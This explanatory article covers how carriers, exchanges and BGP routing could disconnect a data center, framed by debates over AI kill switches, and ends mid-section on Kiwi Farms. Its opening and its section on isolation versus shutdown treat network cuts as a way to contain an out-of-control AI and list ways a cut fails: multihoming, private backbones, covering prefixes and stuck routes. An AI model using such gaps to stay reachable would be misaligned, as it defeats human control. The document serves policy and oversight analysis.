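# Cutting a data center off the internet through carriers, exchanges and routing

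## How is a data center connected to the internet?

A data center is a building that houses servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Cables connect its servers to the outside world through other companies' networks, mostly those of telecommunications carriers. The largest data centers now train and run the most capable AI models, and members of the US Congress from both parties have introduced bills that would require AI developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their products. The debate over these "kill switches" raises the narrower question of whether, if a government wanted to cut off an AI system in a known building, the companies that carry its traffic could do it.

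Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks AI is simpler to stop at a single building or data center. Doing so "could be trivially easy", he says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, because someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access. Staff inside the building can pull a plug, and the site's operator or its electricity supplier can cut the power. Blocking internet access from outside is a job for carriers, which usually own neither the servers nor the building, and whose routers work with addresses and network numbers, not physical locations. How easily they can block a site depends on how it connects to the rest of the internet.

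### Networks, prefixes and routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that pass traffic to one another. Its basic unit is the autonomous system (AS), a network with an identifying number and a routing policy set by one operator. An AS may belong to a university, a carrier that spans continents or a cloud company. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the technical standard for routing between networks, specifies that other networks see an AS as having a single coherent routing plan and a consistent set of destinations reachable through it, however complicated it is inside. The ISP Column (2025), a newsletter on internet engineering, reported 83,739 AS numbers in the routing table on 8 May 2025, which it chose as an ordinary day.

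Routers store routes by prefix, a block of IP addresses that a network announces to other networks as one unit. In IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the Internet Protocol, an address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash in a prefix shows how many of those bits are fixed. A /22 prefix fixes 22 bits and leaves 10 free, so it contains 2^10, or 1,024, addresses. A /24 leaves 8 bits free and contains 256 addresses. IPv6, the newer version, uses the same scheme with longer addresses.

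Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other about prefixes. The network that holds a prefix announces it to its neighbors. A neighbor that accepts the route adds its own AS number to the path and announces the route onward, as far as its agreements with other networks allow. A route pairs a prefix with a chain of networks that leads to it. APNIC, the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, identifies each route in *BGP in review for 2025* (2026) by its prefix and the number of the AS where it originated. A router that receives several paths to the same prefix stores them all, but uses and announces only the one it ranks best. If a neighbor withdraws that path, the router switches to another stored path if it has one.

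### Transit, peering and the places where networks meet

Two kinds of agreement govern most connections between networks. Under a transit agreement, a customer pays a carrier to connect it to the whole internet. The carrier announces the customer's prefixes to other networks so that traffic can reach the customer, and gives the customer routes for sending traffic to the rest of the internet. Under a peering agreement, two networks exchange only their own and their customers' traffic, usually without payment. A network with a hundred peers and no transit carrier can reach only those hundred networks and their customers.

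A few very large carriers, known as tier-1 carriers, reach the whole internet through peering alone and buy transit from nobody. No authority awards the title. Doug Madory of the network-analytics company Kentik counts the American carrier Cogent among them in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (2022), and describes the group as a small set of companies that exchange traffic with one another for free and charge smaller networks for bandwidth. Below them are many smaller carriers. Of the 77,900 networks visible in IPv4 routing at the start of 2026, 11,400 carried traffic for others and 66,500 were edge networks, which did not, according to APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026). A data center with its own AS would normally be an edge network.

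Many networks peer at an internet exchange point (IXP), a shared switching facility where a member with one port can exchange traffic with any other member that agrees to it. Two networks that send each other a lot of traffic often prefer a private interconnect, a dedicated link between them that does not cross a public exchange. Large cloud and content companies also run private backbones between their own sites. APNIC regards the spread of such private distribution networks as possibly the largest single influence on the public internet's recent growth, and concludes that transit matters less than it did for delivering services to users. This trend makes it harder to isolate a data center by calling its transit carriers.

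Multihoming means connecting a network through two or more independent carriers, mainly so that it stays online if one fails. Rostelecom, Russia's state telecommunications company, was multihomed in 2022. It bought transit from Cogent, but Madory also found Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Lumen and Arelion among its suppliers, and expected it to have several alternatives if Cogent left. Having several carriers protects a customer against cable cuts and bankruptcies, and also against a carrier that refuses to serve it.

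### An example facility

A hypothetical data center shows how these parts work together. Its owner also has several data centers elsewhere. This data center has its own AS, a single /22 prefix of 1,024 addresses, and four links out of the building.

| Link | Who is at the other end | What the facility can reach through it |
|---|---|---|
| Transit link A | Carrier A | The whole internet |
| Transit link B | Carrier B | The whole internet |
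| IXP port | The networks that peer with it at the exchange | Those networks and their customers |
| Private link | The owner's backbone | The owner's other sites, and anything beyond them to which the owner relays its traffic |

A /22 is a realistic size for the prefix. Prefixes from /22 to /24 made up 84% of the IPv4 routing table at the end of 2025, by APNIC's count. A /24 is by convention the smallest block that will spread across the whole IPv4 internet, so the facility can announce its addresses as one /22, two /23s, four /24s or some overlapping mixture of these. The 1,024 addresses don't limit the number of machines, because a cluster can hold many thousands of servers on internal addresses that never appear in the global routing table and expose only a few gateways to the outside.

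### One packet, there and back

Suppose a user at home sends a question to an AI model running in this facility. The user's laptop first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives an address inside the facility's /22. The laptop then sends a packet, a small unit of data that carries this address as its destination and the laptop's own address as its sender.

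The packet goes first to the user's access provider. A router there looks up the most specific prefix that covers the destination, which is the /22, and sends the packet to the next hop listed for it, a tier-1 carrier that sells the provider transit. The tier-1 carrier's router does the same lookup and passes the packet to Carrier A, its peer. Carrier A received the route for the /22 directly from its customer, so its router sends the packet down transit link A. The facility's border router forwards it to the right gateway, which passes the request to a server.

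At every step, the router looked only at the destination address. Rekhter and colleagues call this destination-based forwarding. They point out that, because of it, a network cannot use BGP to make a neighbor send its traffic along a different path from the one the neighbor uses for its own traffic to the same destination. The access provider chose the tier-1 carrier, and other networks chose the path from there.

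The reply is routed separately from the request. It is addressed to the laptop, so the facility's border router looks up the access provider's prefix. If the provider also has a port at the exchange and peers with the facility there, the reply can cross the exchange without passing through a transit carrier. If the request had come from another of the owner's data centers, both the request and the reply could have used the private link, bypassing transit carriers and exchanges. Traffic into the facility thus depends on which networks hold a route to the /22, while traffic out of it depends on the routes the facility has received from its neighbors.

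### No central switch

Each router in this chain forwarded the packet using a table it had built from its neighbors' announcements, without consulting a central authority. These tables differ, and APNIC observes that there is "no single authoritative view" of routing between networks. Across the routers that feed two large public collections of routing data, the number of IPv4 prefixes varies by around 50,000 out of about 1.05 million.

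A cut therefore has to come from the networks that hold the routes, and the closer a network is to the facility, the more its decision matters. A distant access provider that discards its route to the /22 affects its own users and the networks that depend on it. If Carrier A discards the route, the facility loses one of the two paths by which most of the internet reaches it, and traffic moves to Carrier B. If both carriers discard it, both paths disappear, but the exchange port and the private link remain. Carriers A and B are competitors, perhaps based in different countries, and each would act on its own contract or on an order from its own government.

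Regional internet registries, such as APNIC, each allocate IP addresses and AS numbers for a whole region and issue the certificates that tie a prefix to its rightful holder. They don't forward the traffic, so a registry could affect the packet above only through what network operators decide to do with its records.

### Why routing has no unit that matches a building

The example facility is simpler than many real ones because it has one AS and one prefix to itself. An AS number identifies an operator, and a large operator can use one number for many buildings. Amazon's main network announced about 155 million IPv4 addresses in some 14,000 separate routes at the end of 2025, according to APNIC. A carrier that dropped every route from that AS to cut off one data center would also cut its own customers off from much of Amazon's cloud.

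Prefixes are narrower, but their use reflects administrative convenience more than geography. A company can divide one prefix among several sites. It can also announce the same prefix from many places at once, a technique called anycast, which directs each user to a nearby site. *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week*, by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports signs that Facebook worked this way and could withdraw a route at one location for maintenance while users were sent to the next one. In such a network, withdrawing a route at one building does not make the addresses unreachable.

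The routing table can also change a great deal without any change to the buildings. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 prefixes. A day later it was announcing 23, covering 3.1 million addresses. APNIC describes the change as a cleanup of the department's routing. Conversely, when fire damaged Cairo's Ramses Central building, a critical telecommunications hub, on 7 July 2025, the routing data showed only an anomaly in the announcements of four networks, with nothing to identify one building.

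A /24 is the smallest address block that can be routed everywhere, so a small site that uses 60 addresses from a /24 it shares with other sites cannot have its own globally accepted route. Carriers do have one record that matches a place, the list of circuits and ports they have installed for each customer. Carrier A can find the port that serves the example facility and disable it without consulting the routing table. But that port belongs only to Carrier A, so disabling it does not affect the other three links.

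### Isolation and shutdown

Cutting every connection between a data center and the outside would leave its machines running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists disconnecting a model that runs on known infrastructure and shutting down its hardware as separate safeguards, and carriers as such can provide only the disconnection. A training run could continue if its data were already on local storage, and a model already in memory could keep processing requests from inside the building.

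Facebook showed the difference by accident on 4 October 2021. Its backbone failed, and its DNS servers withdrew the routes to their own addresses, as they do when they lose contact with the data centers. The servers were unreachable "even though they were still operational" (Facebook, 2021), but nobody outside could tell that they were still running. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by the network operator Cloudflare, compared the effect to someone having "pulled the cables" from Facebook's data centers all at once.

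A carrier that also houses a customer's equipment can sometimes cut off both the network connection and the power. When Cogent ended its services in Russia in March 2022, it told customers in a notice that Madory reproduces that it would take back their ports and IP addresses. It also warned customers with equipment in its racks that it would power the equipment off. If a customer had its own building, Cogent could only take back the ports and addresses.

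*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, treats this division of control as a general problem. It argues that developers, deployers and infrastructure operators can each halt part of such a system, but none of them can halt all of it. It also borrows a distinction from machinery standards between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. A network cut does neither, because it leaves power and cooling on, so it is gentler on the hardware than cutting the power but also less final.

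A reversible disconnection may be enough for a first response. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) counts data centers, networks and power supply among the separate kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI system depends on, and allows that such a system may survive for a time while contained. But he insists that responders must neutralize it before they lift the containment, because otherwise they will be back where they started. In the example facility, someone would have to deal with the machines themselves before Carriers A and B restored service.

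Isolation can make an orderly shutdown harder, since the owner's engineers often manage the servers over the same links that the carriers would cut. Operators guard against this with an out-of-band link, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main network fails. ThousandEyes, observing from outside the network, concluded that Facebook did not seem to have one in 2021. A facility without one would need people with physical access to the machines to shut them down in an orderly way after the cut.

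## What happens when carriers stop routing traffic to a data center?

A carrier can stop serving a customer like the example facility by closing the BGP session between their routers, filtering out the customer's prefix, or null-routing the prefix, which makes the carrier's routers discard any packet addressed to it. The choice affects which direction of traffic stops and whether other networks switch to the facility's second carrier.

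### Closing, filtering and null-routing

If Carrier A closes the session, its routers delete the route to the /22 that they learned over it and send withdrawals to the networks they had announced it to. The facility's border router deletes every route it received from Carrier A. Traffic on transit link A stops in both directions because neither side has a route over the link, although the cable still works. Disabling the port has the same effect because the session runs over that port.

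With a filter, Carrier A keeps the session open but rejects the facility's announcement. Other networks again lose the path through Carrier A, but the facility still receives Carrier A's routes to the rest of the internet, so its border router can keep sending packets over link A. Those packets arrive because the routers along the way have routes to their destinations. Replies can return only if some carrier still announces the facility's /22. Otherwise, the first router without a matching route discards them.

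Most applications fail when carriers stop routing traffic to a data center, because TCP, the protocol behind web pages and file transfers, normally exchanges packets in both directions before it sends any data. UDP, a simpler protocol, doesn't wait for an answer, so a machine inside could in principle keep sending data to a recipient that expected it. Some carriers, however, discard a customer's packets if they have no route back to the source address, which stops this outgoing traffic too. Carriers' filters also have to reject route announcements for any part of the facility's address block. If they rejected only the /22, the facility could announce the same addresses as two /23s.

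A null route discards packets without withdrawing the route announcement. If Carrier A null-routes the /22 but keeps announcing it, other networks that send traffic through Carrier A continue to do so. BGP compares announced paths without testing whether packets arrive, so these networks don't switch to Carrier B. For a multihomed customer, this is worse than losing its session with Carrier A, at least until the customer notices and closes that session itself.

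| Carrier A's action | Traffic to the facility over link A | Traffic from the facility over link A | Do other networks switch to Carrier B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the session | Stops | Stops | Yes |
| Filters the prefix | Stops | Can continue | Yes |
| Null-routes the prefix but still announces it | Carrier A discards it | Can continue | No |

### Blackholing at the customer's request

Carriers mostly use null routes, which discard all traffic to an address, to help customers. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood one address with traffic, which can fill links that other customers share. The network under attack can ask its neighbors for remotely triggered blackholing. The neighbors then drop all traffic to that address, as DENOG's *Blackhole Routing*, a guide by German network operators, explains. Legitimate users can no longer reach the address, but the rest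 of the network stays up.

Operators used to signal requests to discard traffic in different ways. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016), also known as RFC 7999, defined a common label for these requests. A network announces the address under attack with the label attached, and a neighbor that has agreed to the scheme discards traffic to that address. Each operator chooses whether to honor the label. The receiving network should not pass the announcement on, and must accept it only for addresses that the sender is entitled to announce. Requests usually cover a single address so that neighboring addresses stay reachable. *Blackholing*, the rules of the Thai internet exchange BKNIX, limits each request to one address from the member's own block.

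These conditions make RFC 7999 a poor tool for cutting off somebody else. If a government or rival network sent the label for the facility's addresses, neighbors that followed the rules would filter it out. The facility's owner could use it, without a court order, to ask both carriers to block selected gateways within its /22. If the owner were unwilling, a carrier would have to configure the null route itself.

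### The example facility loses its carriers

If Carrier A closes its session with the facility, the tier-1 carrier in the earlier example receives a withdrawal from Carrier A and switches to a stored path through Carrier B. It then announces the new path to the home user's access provider. Packets reach the same gateway by a different route, and the user may notice a short interruption or nothing at all.

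Carrier A's other customers can still reach the data center. Carrier B announces the /22 to its peers, and if Carrier A is one of them, Carrier A now delivers its customers' traffic through Carrier B. To block that traffic, Carrier A would have to null-route the prefix or reject Carrier B's route to it.

When Carrier B closes its session too, the tier-1 carrier has no path left and withdraws the route from the access provider. If the provider has no other path, its router discards packets for the /22. The hosting company McColo lost its carriers this way in 2008. The example facility would still have its exchange port and private link, and the home user would stay connected if the access provider peered with the facility at the exchange.

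The outcome changes if the owner also announces a larger block that contains the /22, such as a /16 (65,536 addresses), from another of its data centers. Routers prefer the most specific matching prefix, so they use the /22 while it exists. Once both carriers have dropped the /22, routers fall back to the /16 and send the facility's traffic to the other site, which can forward it over the backbone. Carriers could prevent this by dropping the /16 too, but every other site that uses it would also lose its addresses. They could instead null-route only the /22, but that would require the cooperation of the carriers at the other site, where the traffic now enters.

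### Losing a peer, and the Sprint–Cogent split

Losing peering normally matters much less. If the exchange closed the facility's port, traffic that had crossed it would move to Carriers A and B, because their transit service reaches the whole internet. The owner would pay for more transit, and some users would see slower responses.

Tier-1 carriers are the exception, since they buy no transit to fall back on. Two such carriers, the American companies Sprint and Cogent, fell out over their peering agreement in 2008. According to The Register's *Sprint accused of 'partitioning internet'* (2008), Sprint said that Cogent had failed to meet agreed traffic levels and refused to pay the resulting fee, while Cogent accused Sprint of trying to change how they measured traffic. Each company sued the other, and Sprint disconnected Cogent without waiting for the courts. According to Sprint's statement,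 reproduced in *Sprint and Cogent reconnect, but for how long?* (2008), it gave 30 days' notice and then removed one or two ports a week from 7 October. It disconnected the last two of ten on 30 October.

Disconnecting those last two ports caused the break. American and Canadian universities lost contact with each other, Maine state officials couldn't connect to many town governments, and millions of Sprint's wireless customers lost access to thousands of websites, according to OpenNet Initiative's *The Day The Web Went Dead* (2008). The US and Canadian telecommunications regulators took no action. Gilmore explained to other network operators in *Sprint v. Cogent, some clarity & facts* (2008) that traffic could not route around the break without transit, which neither company bought.

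Customers with a second carrier could switch to it, but those with only one could not, and the damage spread to smaller networks that depended on a single tier-1 carrier. Epstein (2008), in *Sprint / Cogent*, reported that WV Fiber, a network with more than seven million users, bought transit only from Sprint. Cogent had ended its peering with WV Fiber the year before, so after Sprint cut its connection to Cogent, WV Fiber and Cogent had no path to each other. Sprint restored the connection on Sunday 2 November and called the move temporary, according to a news report that Lyon (2008) posted to the operators' discussion.

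At its worst, the dispute cut off only the customers of two carriers from each other, and both groups could still reach most of the internet. If a tier-1 carrier refused all traffic for one data center, the effect would be similar. Networks that depended on that carrier alone would lose access to the facility, and the rest could reach it through other carriers.

### How long a withdrawal takes

Routers across the internet take time to stop using a route that has gone. Suppose an access provider buys transit from two tier-1 carriers that both reach the facility through Carrier B. After Carrier B drops the /22, the first tier-1 carrier's withdrawal arrives. The provider's router switches to the path through the second carrier and announces it to the provider's customers, although that path no longer works. Seconds later the second carrier's withdrawal arrives, and the router withdraws the route.

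Engineers call this path hunting. It explains why a withdrawal produces about ten times as many announcements as withdrawal messages, as reported in APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026). Each round also takes time, because routers commonly wait 27 to 30 seconds between updates. APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) gives both this figure and the delay as the most likely reason that the volume of routing messages stays manageable.

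Early measurements suggested that the process was very slow. *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues, 2001; first presented in 2000) reports two years of measurements of several hundred thousand routing faults, some of them injected deliberately by machines at major exchange points. Routers could take tens of minutes to reach a consistent view of the network, and users lost connections intermittently in the meantime.

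Later measurements found shorter times. *How a routing prefix travels through the internet*, from RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, found that a new prefix reached half of its monitoring points within 10 seconds. After a withdrawal, it took about two minutes for the share that still had the route to fall below 10%. APNIC's report for 2025 puts the average time to settle after a change at 20 to 45 seconds in IPv4 and 40 to 50 in IPv6. Those averages come from a single vantage point and include every kind of update, so they probably understate how long a complete withdrawal takes.

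The newest test of withdrawals found longer delays. In October 2025 Cloudflare announced a small test prefix inside a larger one, then withdrew the small one everywhere. Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) reports that most major networks took around six minutes to fall back to the larger prefix, and that in other cases the delay had lasted more than ten. Cloudflare suspected that its thousands of connections partly caused the delay, since an old path can survive at each neighbor. When it announced and withdrew the small prefix through a local provider instead, the old route lasted only about 20 seconds in the tier-1 networks.

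The example facility, with two carriers and one exchange, resembles the local provider more than Cloudflare, but small networks don't always recover that quickly. *Soliciting your opinions on Internet routing* (Vanbever, 2017) replies to a small-network operator who wrote that, after the loss of a transit link, outgoing traffic moved fairly fast but incoming traffic could take 5 to 15 minutes. Incoming traffic takes longer because its path depends on other networks' routers, whereas the operator's own routers choose the outgoing path.

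The carrier's own routers also take time to respond. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) tested how routing changes spread inside a single network and found that, in the laboratory, withdrawals consistently caused longer losses of reachability than other routing changes. A carrier can still stop traffic on its own link as soon as its own routers have acted, without waiting for distant networks. The longer times matter most when the facility still has another carrier and its users are waiting for traffic to move there.

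### Routes that outlive the withdrawal

Some routers never process the withdrawal and keep the old route, which network engineers call a stuck or zombie route. Fontugne, Bautista and colleagues (2019), in *BGP Zombies*, monitored 27 test prefixes that their holder withdrew every four hours, and usually found more than one case a day in which some routers still held a withdrawn prefix.

Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues (2025) found in *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies* that this earlier count was too high because it treated a route that stayed stuck through several test cycles as a new outbreak each time. One such route could have been counted 21 times. In their own June 2024 test, they announced up to 96 IPv6 prefixes a day to more than 1,700 directly connected networks and withdrew each after 15 minutes. At least one monitored router still held the route in 6.6% of cases 90 minutes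 after the withdrawal, and in about 2% after three hours. These figures exclude three unreliable routers, which would have raised them considerably.

A few routes lasted far longer. One prefix disappeared from every monitored router, came back a week later without a new announcement from its holder, and was visible on and off for about eight and a half months. The researchers suggest that resetting a session on an affected router can spread an old route to new networks. They tested only IPv6 because they estimated the IPv4 addresses for an equivalent experiment would cost more than $500,000.

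For a full disconnection, stuck routes matter less than these durations suggest. A distant router with an old route to the facility sends packets toward Carrier A or B, but neither carrier will deliver them over its closed link. The packets may circle between two networks until a router discards them, as Cloudflare saw between several large carriers in its tests. Stuck routes could still make the facility look reachable in public routing data, so a check of the cut should send packets as well as look at routes.

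Stuck routes do more harm when only Carrier A has left. If a network keeps its old path through Carrier A, and Carrier A's remaining path to the facility leads back through that network, packets loop even though Carrier B is working. Nobody outside the affected network can clear its routers. An operator signing as Hank (2026) asked on a mailing list for network engineers how he, as a non-customer, could get one large carrier to stop spreading such routes. In 2024 BGP's designers added a timer that closes a session when the other router has stopped reading messages, but ThousandEyes' *BGP Stuck Route Observatory* still describes stuck routes as prevalent.

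### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's accidental disconnection is the best-documented case of a very large operator dropping out of the routing system. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess the available capacity of the company's backbone, and it took down all of the backbone's connections. A bug stopped Facebook's tool for catching such mistakes from blocking the command.

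With the backbone down, the DNS servers at Facebook's smaller sites, which link the backbone to the public internet, withdrew their own routes. From outside, Cloudflare recorded the following sequence, in UTC:

| Time | What Cloudflare observed |
|---|---|
| 15:40 | A burst of routing changes from Facebook's network |
| About 15:50 | Its DNS service can no longer look up facebook.com |
| 15:58 | Its engineers notice that the routes to Facebook's DNS servers have gone |
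| About 21:00 | Routing activity from Facebook resumes |
| 21:17 | Routing activity peaks |
| 21:20 | Lookups of facebook.com work again |
| 21:28 | Facebook appears to be reconnected |

Some of Facebook's routes remained. Cloudflare found that the /23 containing one of the DNS servers had gone from the routing table, but a /17 covering the same address was still there. Routers could fall back to the larger block, as in the /16 example, but this didn't help because the network behind it was broken. Without DNS, users couldn't find Facebook's services even at addresses that still had routes. Apps and people kept retrying, and public DNS services received about 30 times their usual number of queries for Facebook's names.

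Restoring service took hours, partly because the outage had also disabled the tools for fixing it. Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the normal network, and many internal tools needed DNS, which was unavailable. Facebook said its out-of-band access was down as well. The company sent engineers to the data centers, where security measures slowed their entry. The routers were also designed to be hard to modify, even for someone with physical access. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* puts the total loss of service at more than seven hours, longer than the gap in Cloudflare's DNS record.

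If carriers had dropped Facebook's routes, the company's backbone would have stayed up, so engineers at one site could still have managed the machines at another. Facebook's mistake took down the backbone too, and in that respect it isolated the data centers more thoroughly.

Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that a sudden return of traffic after reconnection could overload electrical systems and cause new crashes. It therefore brought services back gradually, using procedures it had practiced in drills that took a service, a data center or a whole region offline, though it had never rehearsed the loss of the entire backbone.

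## What happened when carriers cut off single hosting companies?

Carriers have deliberately cut off companies, mostly small hosting firms whose customers sent spam or spread malware. These firms typically had their own AS, a few address blocks and very few transit carriers, much like the example facility without the private link. The best-measured case is McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, which lost both its carriers in November 2008.

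### McColo loses both carriers

McColo's servers were in San Jose, but the people who controlled the company were in Moscow, according to *Another one bytes the dust* by Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of addresses that send spam. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, lists child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and botnet controllers among what McColo's customers kept on its machines. A botnet is a large group of infected computers that take orders from a few control servers. McColo hosted the control servers for six major botnets, while the infected computers that sent the spam were in homes and offices around the world.

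Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for years, but complaints had achieved little. According to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008), Brian Krebs, who wrote a security blog for the Washington Post, spent several months collecting evidence, and security researchers supplied more. He then contacted McColo's two upstream carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both withdrew their service. Six botnets lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell worldwide almost at once.

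Carriers cut McColo off on Tuesday 11 November 2008, though some sources give the next day. Clayton puts the cut late that evening UK time, which was Tuesday afternoon in California. Miller (2008), in *Providers Unplug Web Host, Spam Plummets*, also gives Tuesday, and Evron (2008), in *McColo*, forwarded to other network operators a message about the cut that was written at 18:22 Pacific time that day. Spamhaus gives Wednesday 12 November. Symantec's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008), a press release issued in Sydney on 26 November, gives "exactly two weeks ago", which is also the 12th. It was already Wednesday in Sydney when the carriers acted, and elsewhere Wednesday was the first full day without McColo.

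### How far spam fell

Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, checked the reports against seven weeks of incoming email at one UK internet provider, from 6 October to 24 November 2008. The provider had about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. Legitimate email stayed fairly constant, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, but spam dropped from the Tuesday of the cut and became steadier. Before the cut, spam volume had varied hugely from day to day, which Clayton takes as a sign that a small number of senders produced much of it.

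The size of the drop in spam depended on which stage of the provider's filtering Clayton measured. The provider rejected some email with simple checks before a content filter scanned the rest. One check, which refused messages to addresses that didn't exist, stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the cutoff and about 50,000 a day afterward. Rejections based on blocklists also fell by more than spam as a whole, but the provider used blocklists for only a few customers, and Clayton had usable figures for them only for the first half of November.

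This helps to explain why published estimates of the worldwide fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suggests that the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of what botnets sent. Spamhaus itself saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts, and Symantec reported a fall of 65%. Clayton's measurement is the most carefully described of the three, but it covers a single provider and ends 13 days after the cut.

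### The return through Telia

McColo came back online on Saturday 15 November 2008. Spamhaus reports that McColo had found a reseller of network capacity, which connected it to the San Jose router of Telia, a large European carrier. Spamhaus assumed the reseller had not heard that McColo had been cut off. Telia cut the connection after complaints.

Spamhaus says McColo's restored link lasted no more than a few hours, while a press report quoted in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* gives about 12 hours. According to that report, the security company Trend Micro saw McColo send up to 15 megabytes of data per second to servers in Russia, and researchers at another company, FireEye, saw computers in the Rustock botnet receive instructions to report to a new control server there. eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* reports that FireEye thought thousands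 of Rustock machines had probably switched to the new server.

Telia's withdrawal did not remove every route either. The next day Kuenzler (2008), who ran a Swiss network, noticed that his routers still had McColo's prefixes. They came from a route server, a machine that passes routes between the members of an exchange, at an exchange in Los Angeles. McColo no longer appeared on the exchange's list of members but still seemed to be connected. He filtered the routes in his own network and suggested that the exchange's operator "pull their plug, too". (Bitcanal, a Portuguese hosting company cut off in 2018, lost its exchange ports as well as its transit.)

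Spam recovered within months. Symantec reported on 26 November that it was back to two-thirds of its former level. Somewhat later, the security company Marshal8e6, quoted in eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*, put spam at only about 40% of its September level, but double its low point. DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, found that 87% of the regions that sent spam sent less after the shutdown, and that the total had since returned to its earlier level.

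One large botnet, Srizbi, recovered without Telia's help. Its infected machines could look for new control servers under other domain names, and a security firm had been registering those names first to keep the criminals out. When the firm stopped, the machines connected to new control servers in Estonia, according to *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008). The carriers had isolated the building in San Jose, but the infected computers elsewhere were still running and needed only the address of a new server.

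### Atrivo and the next carrier

Two months before McColo was cut off, carriers had pressured Atrivo, a San Francisco host that also traded as Intercage. By 12 September 2008 it had lost earlier carriers and found a new one, Pacific Internet Exchange, as Sachs (2008) told other operators. That carrier disconnected it on the evening of 20 September. Kacperski (2008), writing for the company in *Atrivo/Intercage*, said Pacific Internet Exchange had acted under pressure from NTT, a much larger carrier. When he contacted NTT, he was told that its contract was with Pacific Internet Exchange, not Atrivo.

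Wall (2008), another operator, expected Atrivo to find a replacement easily, because dozens of carriers already had equipment in the same building and it was a buyer's market. Morrow (2008) noticed from the AS paths that Atrivo's routes were visible again by the afternoon of 22 September through a company called UnitedLayer, less than two days after they had disappeared.

Some of Atrivo's address blocks never depended on the new carrier. In a message quoted by Evron (2008) in *Atrivo/Intercage*, Paul Ferguson warned operators not to celebrate because many of the blocks had already moved to other hosts. Atrivo went offline in October, and its disconnection pushed customers toward McColo. According to Spamhaus, investigators found that many of McColo's control servers had previously been at Atrivo.

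### A court order against 3FN

In June 2009, a federal court in California ordered the upstream carriers and data centers of Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN, to stop serving it. The temporary restraining order also froze the company's assets. The US Federal Trade Commission had accused 3FN of recruiting criminals as customers, hosting control servers for more than 4,500 malicious programs, and moving offending customers to other addresses it controlled when complaints came in.

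The carriers disconnected 3FN on 2 June 2009, two days before the FTC announced the case (Claburn, 2009, *FTC Shuts Down 'Worst ISP In U.S.'*). Menn (2009) reported in *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider* that the FTC had never before sued an internet provider and shut it down immediately. The court renewed the shutdown order with a preliminary injunction on 15 June and later made it permanent. A receiver took the servers to sell them, and 3FN had to hand over $1.08 million, the FTC (2010) announced.

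Part of the evidence came from McColo. Investigators at NASA had traced intrusions into its computers to McColo's servers, and a search warrant then turned up instant messages between 3FN's staff and customers, according to Associated Press' *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider* (2009).

The order against 3FN blocked several of the ways McColo and Atrivo had got back online. It bound all of 3FN's carriers at once, so the FTC didn't have to persuade any of them. It also covered the data centers, which could otherwise have sold 3FN a new link or let it move its machines, and the asset freeze made it harder to pay a reseller. The FTC could do all this because 3FN's servers and suppliers were within a US court's jurisdiction.

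### SSHPsychos moves before the null route

In 2015 carriers targeted addresses instead of a company's connection. A group that researchers named SSHPsychos was trying to guess the administrator passwords of servers all over the internet through SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote server. It used a list of more than 300,000 passwords and installed software for denial-of-service attacks wherever it got in. According to Black Lotus Labs' *It Takes a Village* (2015), the carrier Level 3 calculated that the group at times produced more than 35% of all SSH traffic on the internet.

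The scanning came from a /23, a block of 512 addresses. Level 3 checked that no legitimate traffic used the block and notified the providers concerned before acting. Talos, the Cisco security team that had been tracking the group, reported in *Threat Spotlight* that on 30 March the block went almost silent and the same scanning started from a new /23. Neither Cisco nor Level 3 says the notice tipped the group off, though the timing suggests it. On 7 April Level 3 null-routed both blocks.

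The null route blocked only traffic that would have crossed Level 3's network, and other carriers continued to deliver the rest. Level 3 asked them to do the same. Cisco Talos hoped only to slow the group, perhaps "for a short period". Mikulasik (2015), a network operator, called the action "pretty ineffective" because the group had already moved once and could do so again. An operator who signed as Blake noticed that the blocked network had begun to announce smaller /24 blocks, which a null route for the /23 alone might miss. He also asked why a carrier and an equipment maker were doing this instead of the police.

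### Kiwi Farms and a refusal several steps away

The hosting companies in these cases were accused of aiding crime. Kiwi Farms, an online forum whose members harass people and publish their personal details, raised the harder question of whether carriers should cut off a site for what people write there. A campaign against the forum began in August 2022, after a false report sent armed police to a Canadian transgender activist's home. On 3 September, Cloudflare stopped protecting the site from denial-of-service attacks, and two other protection services did the same within two weeks.

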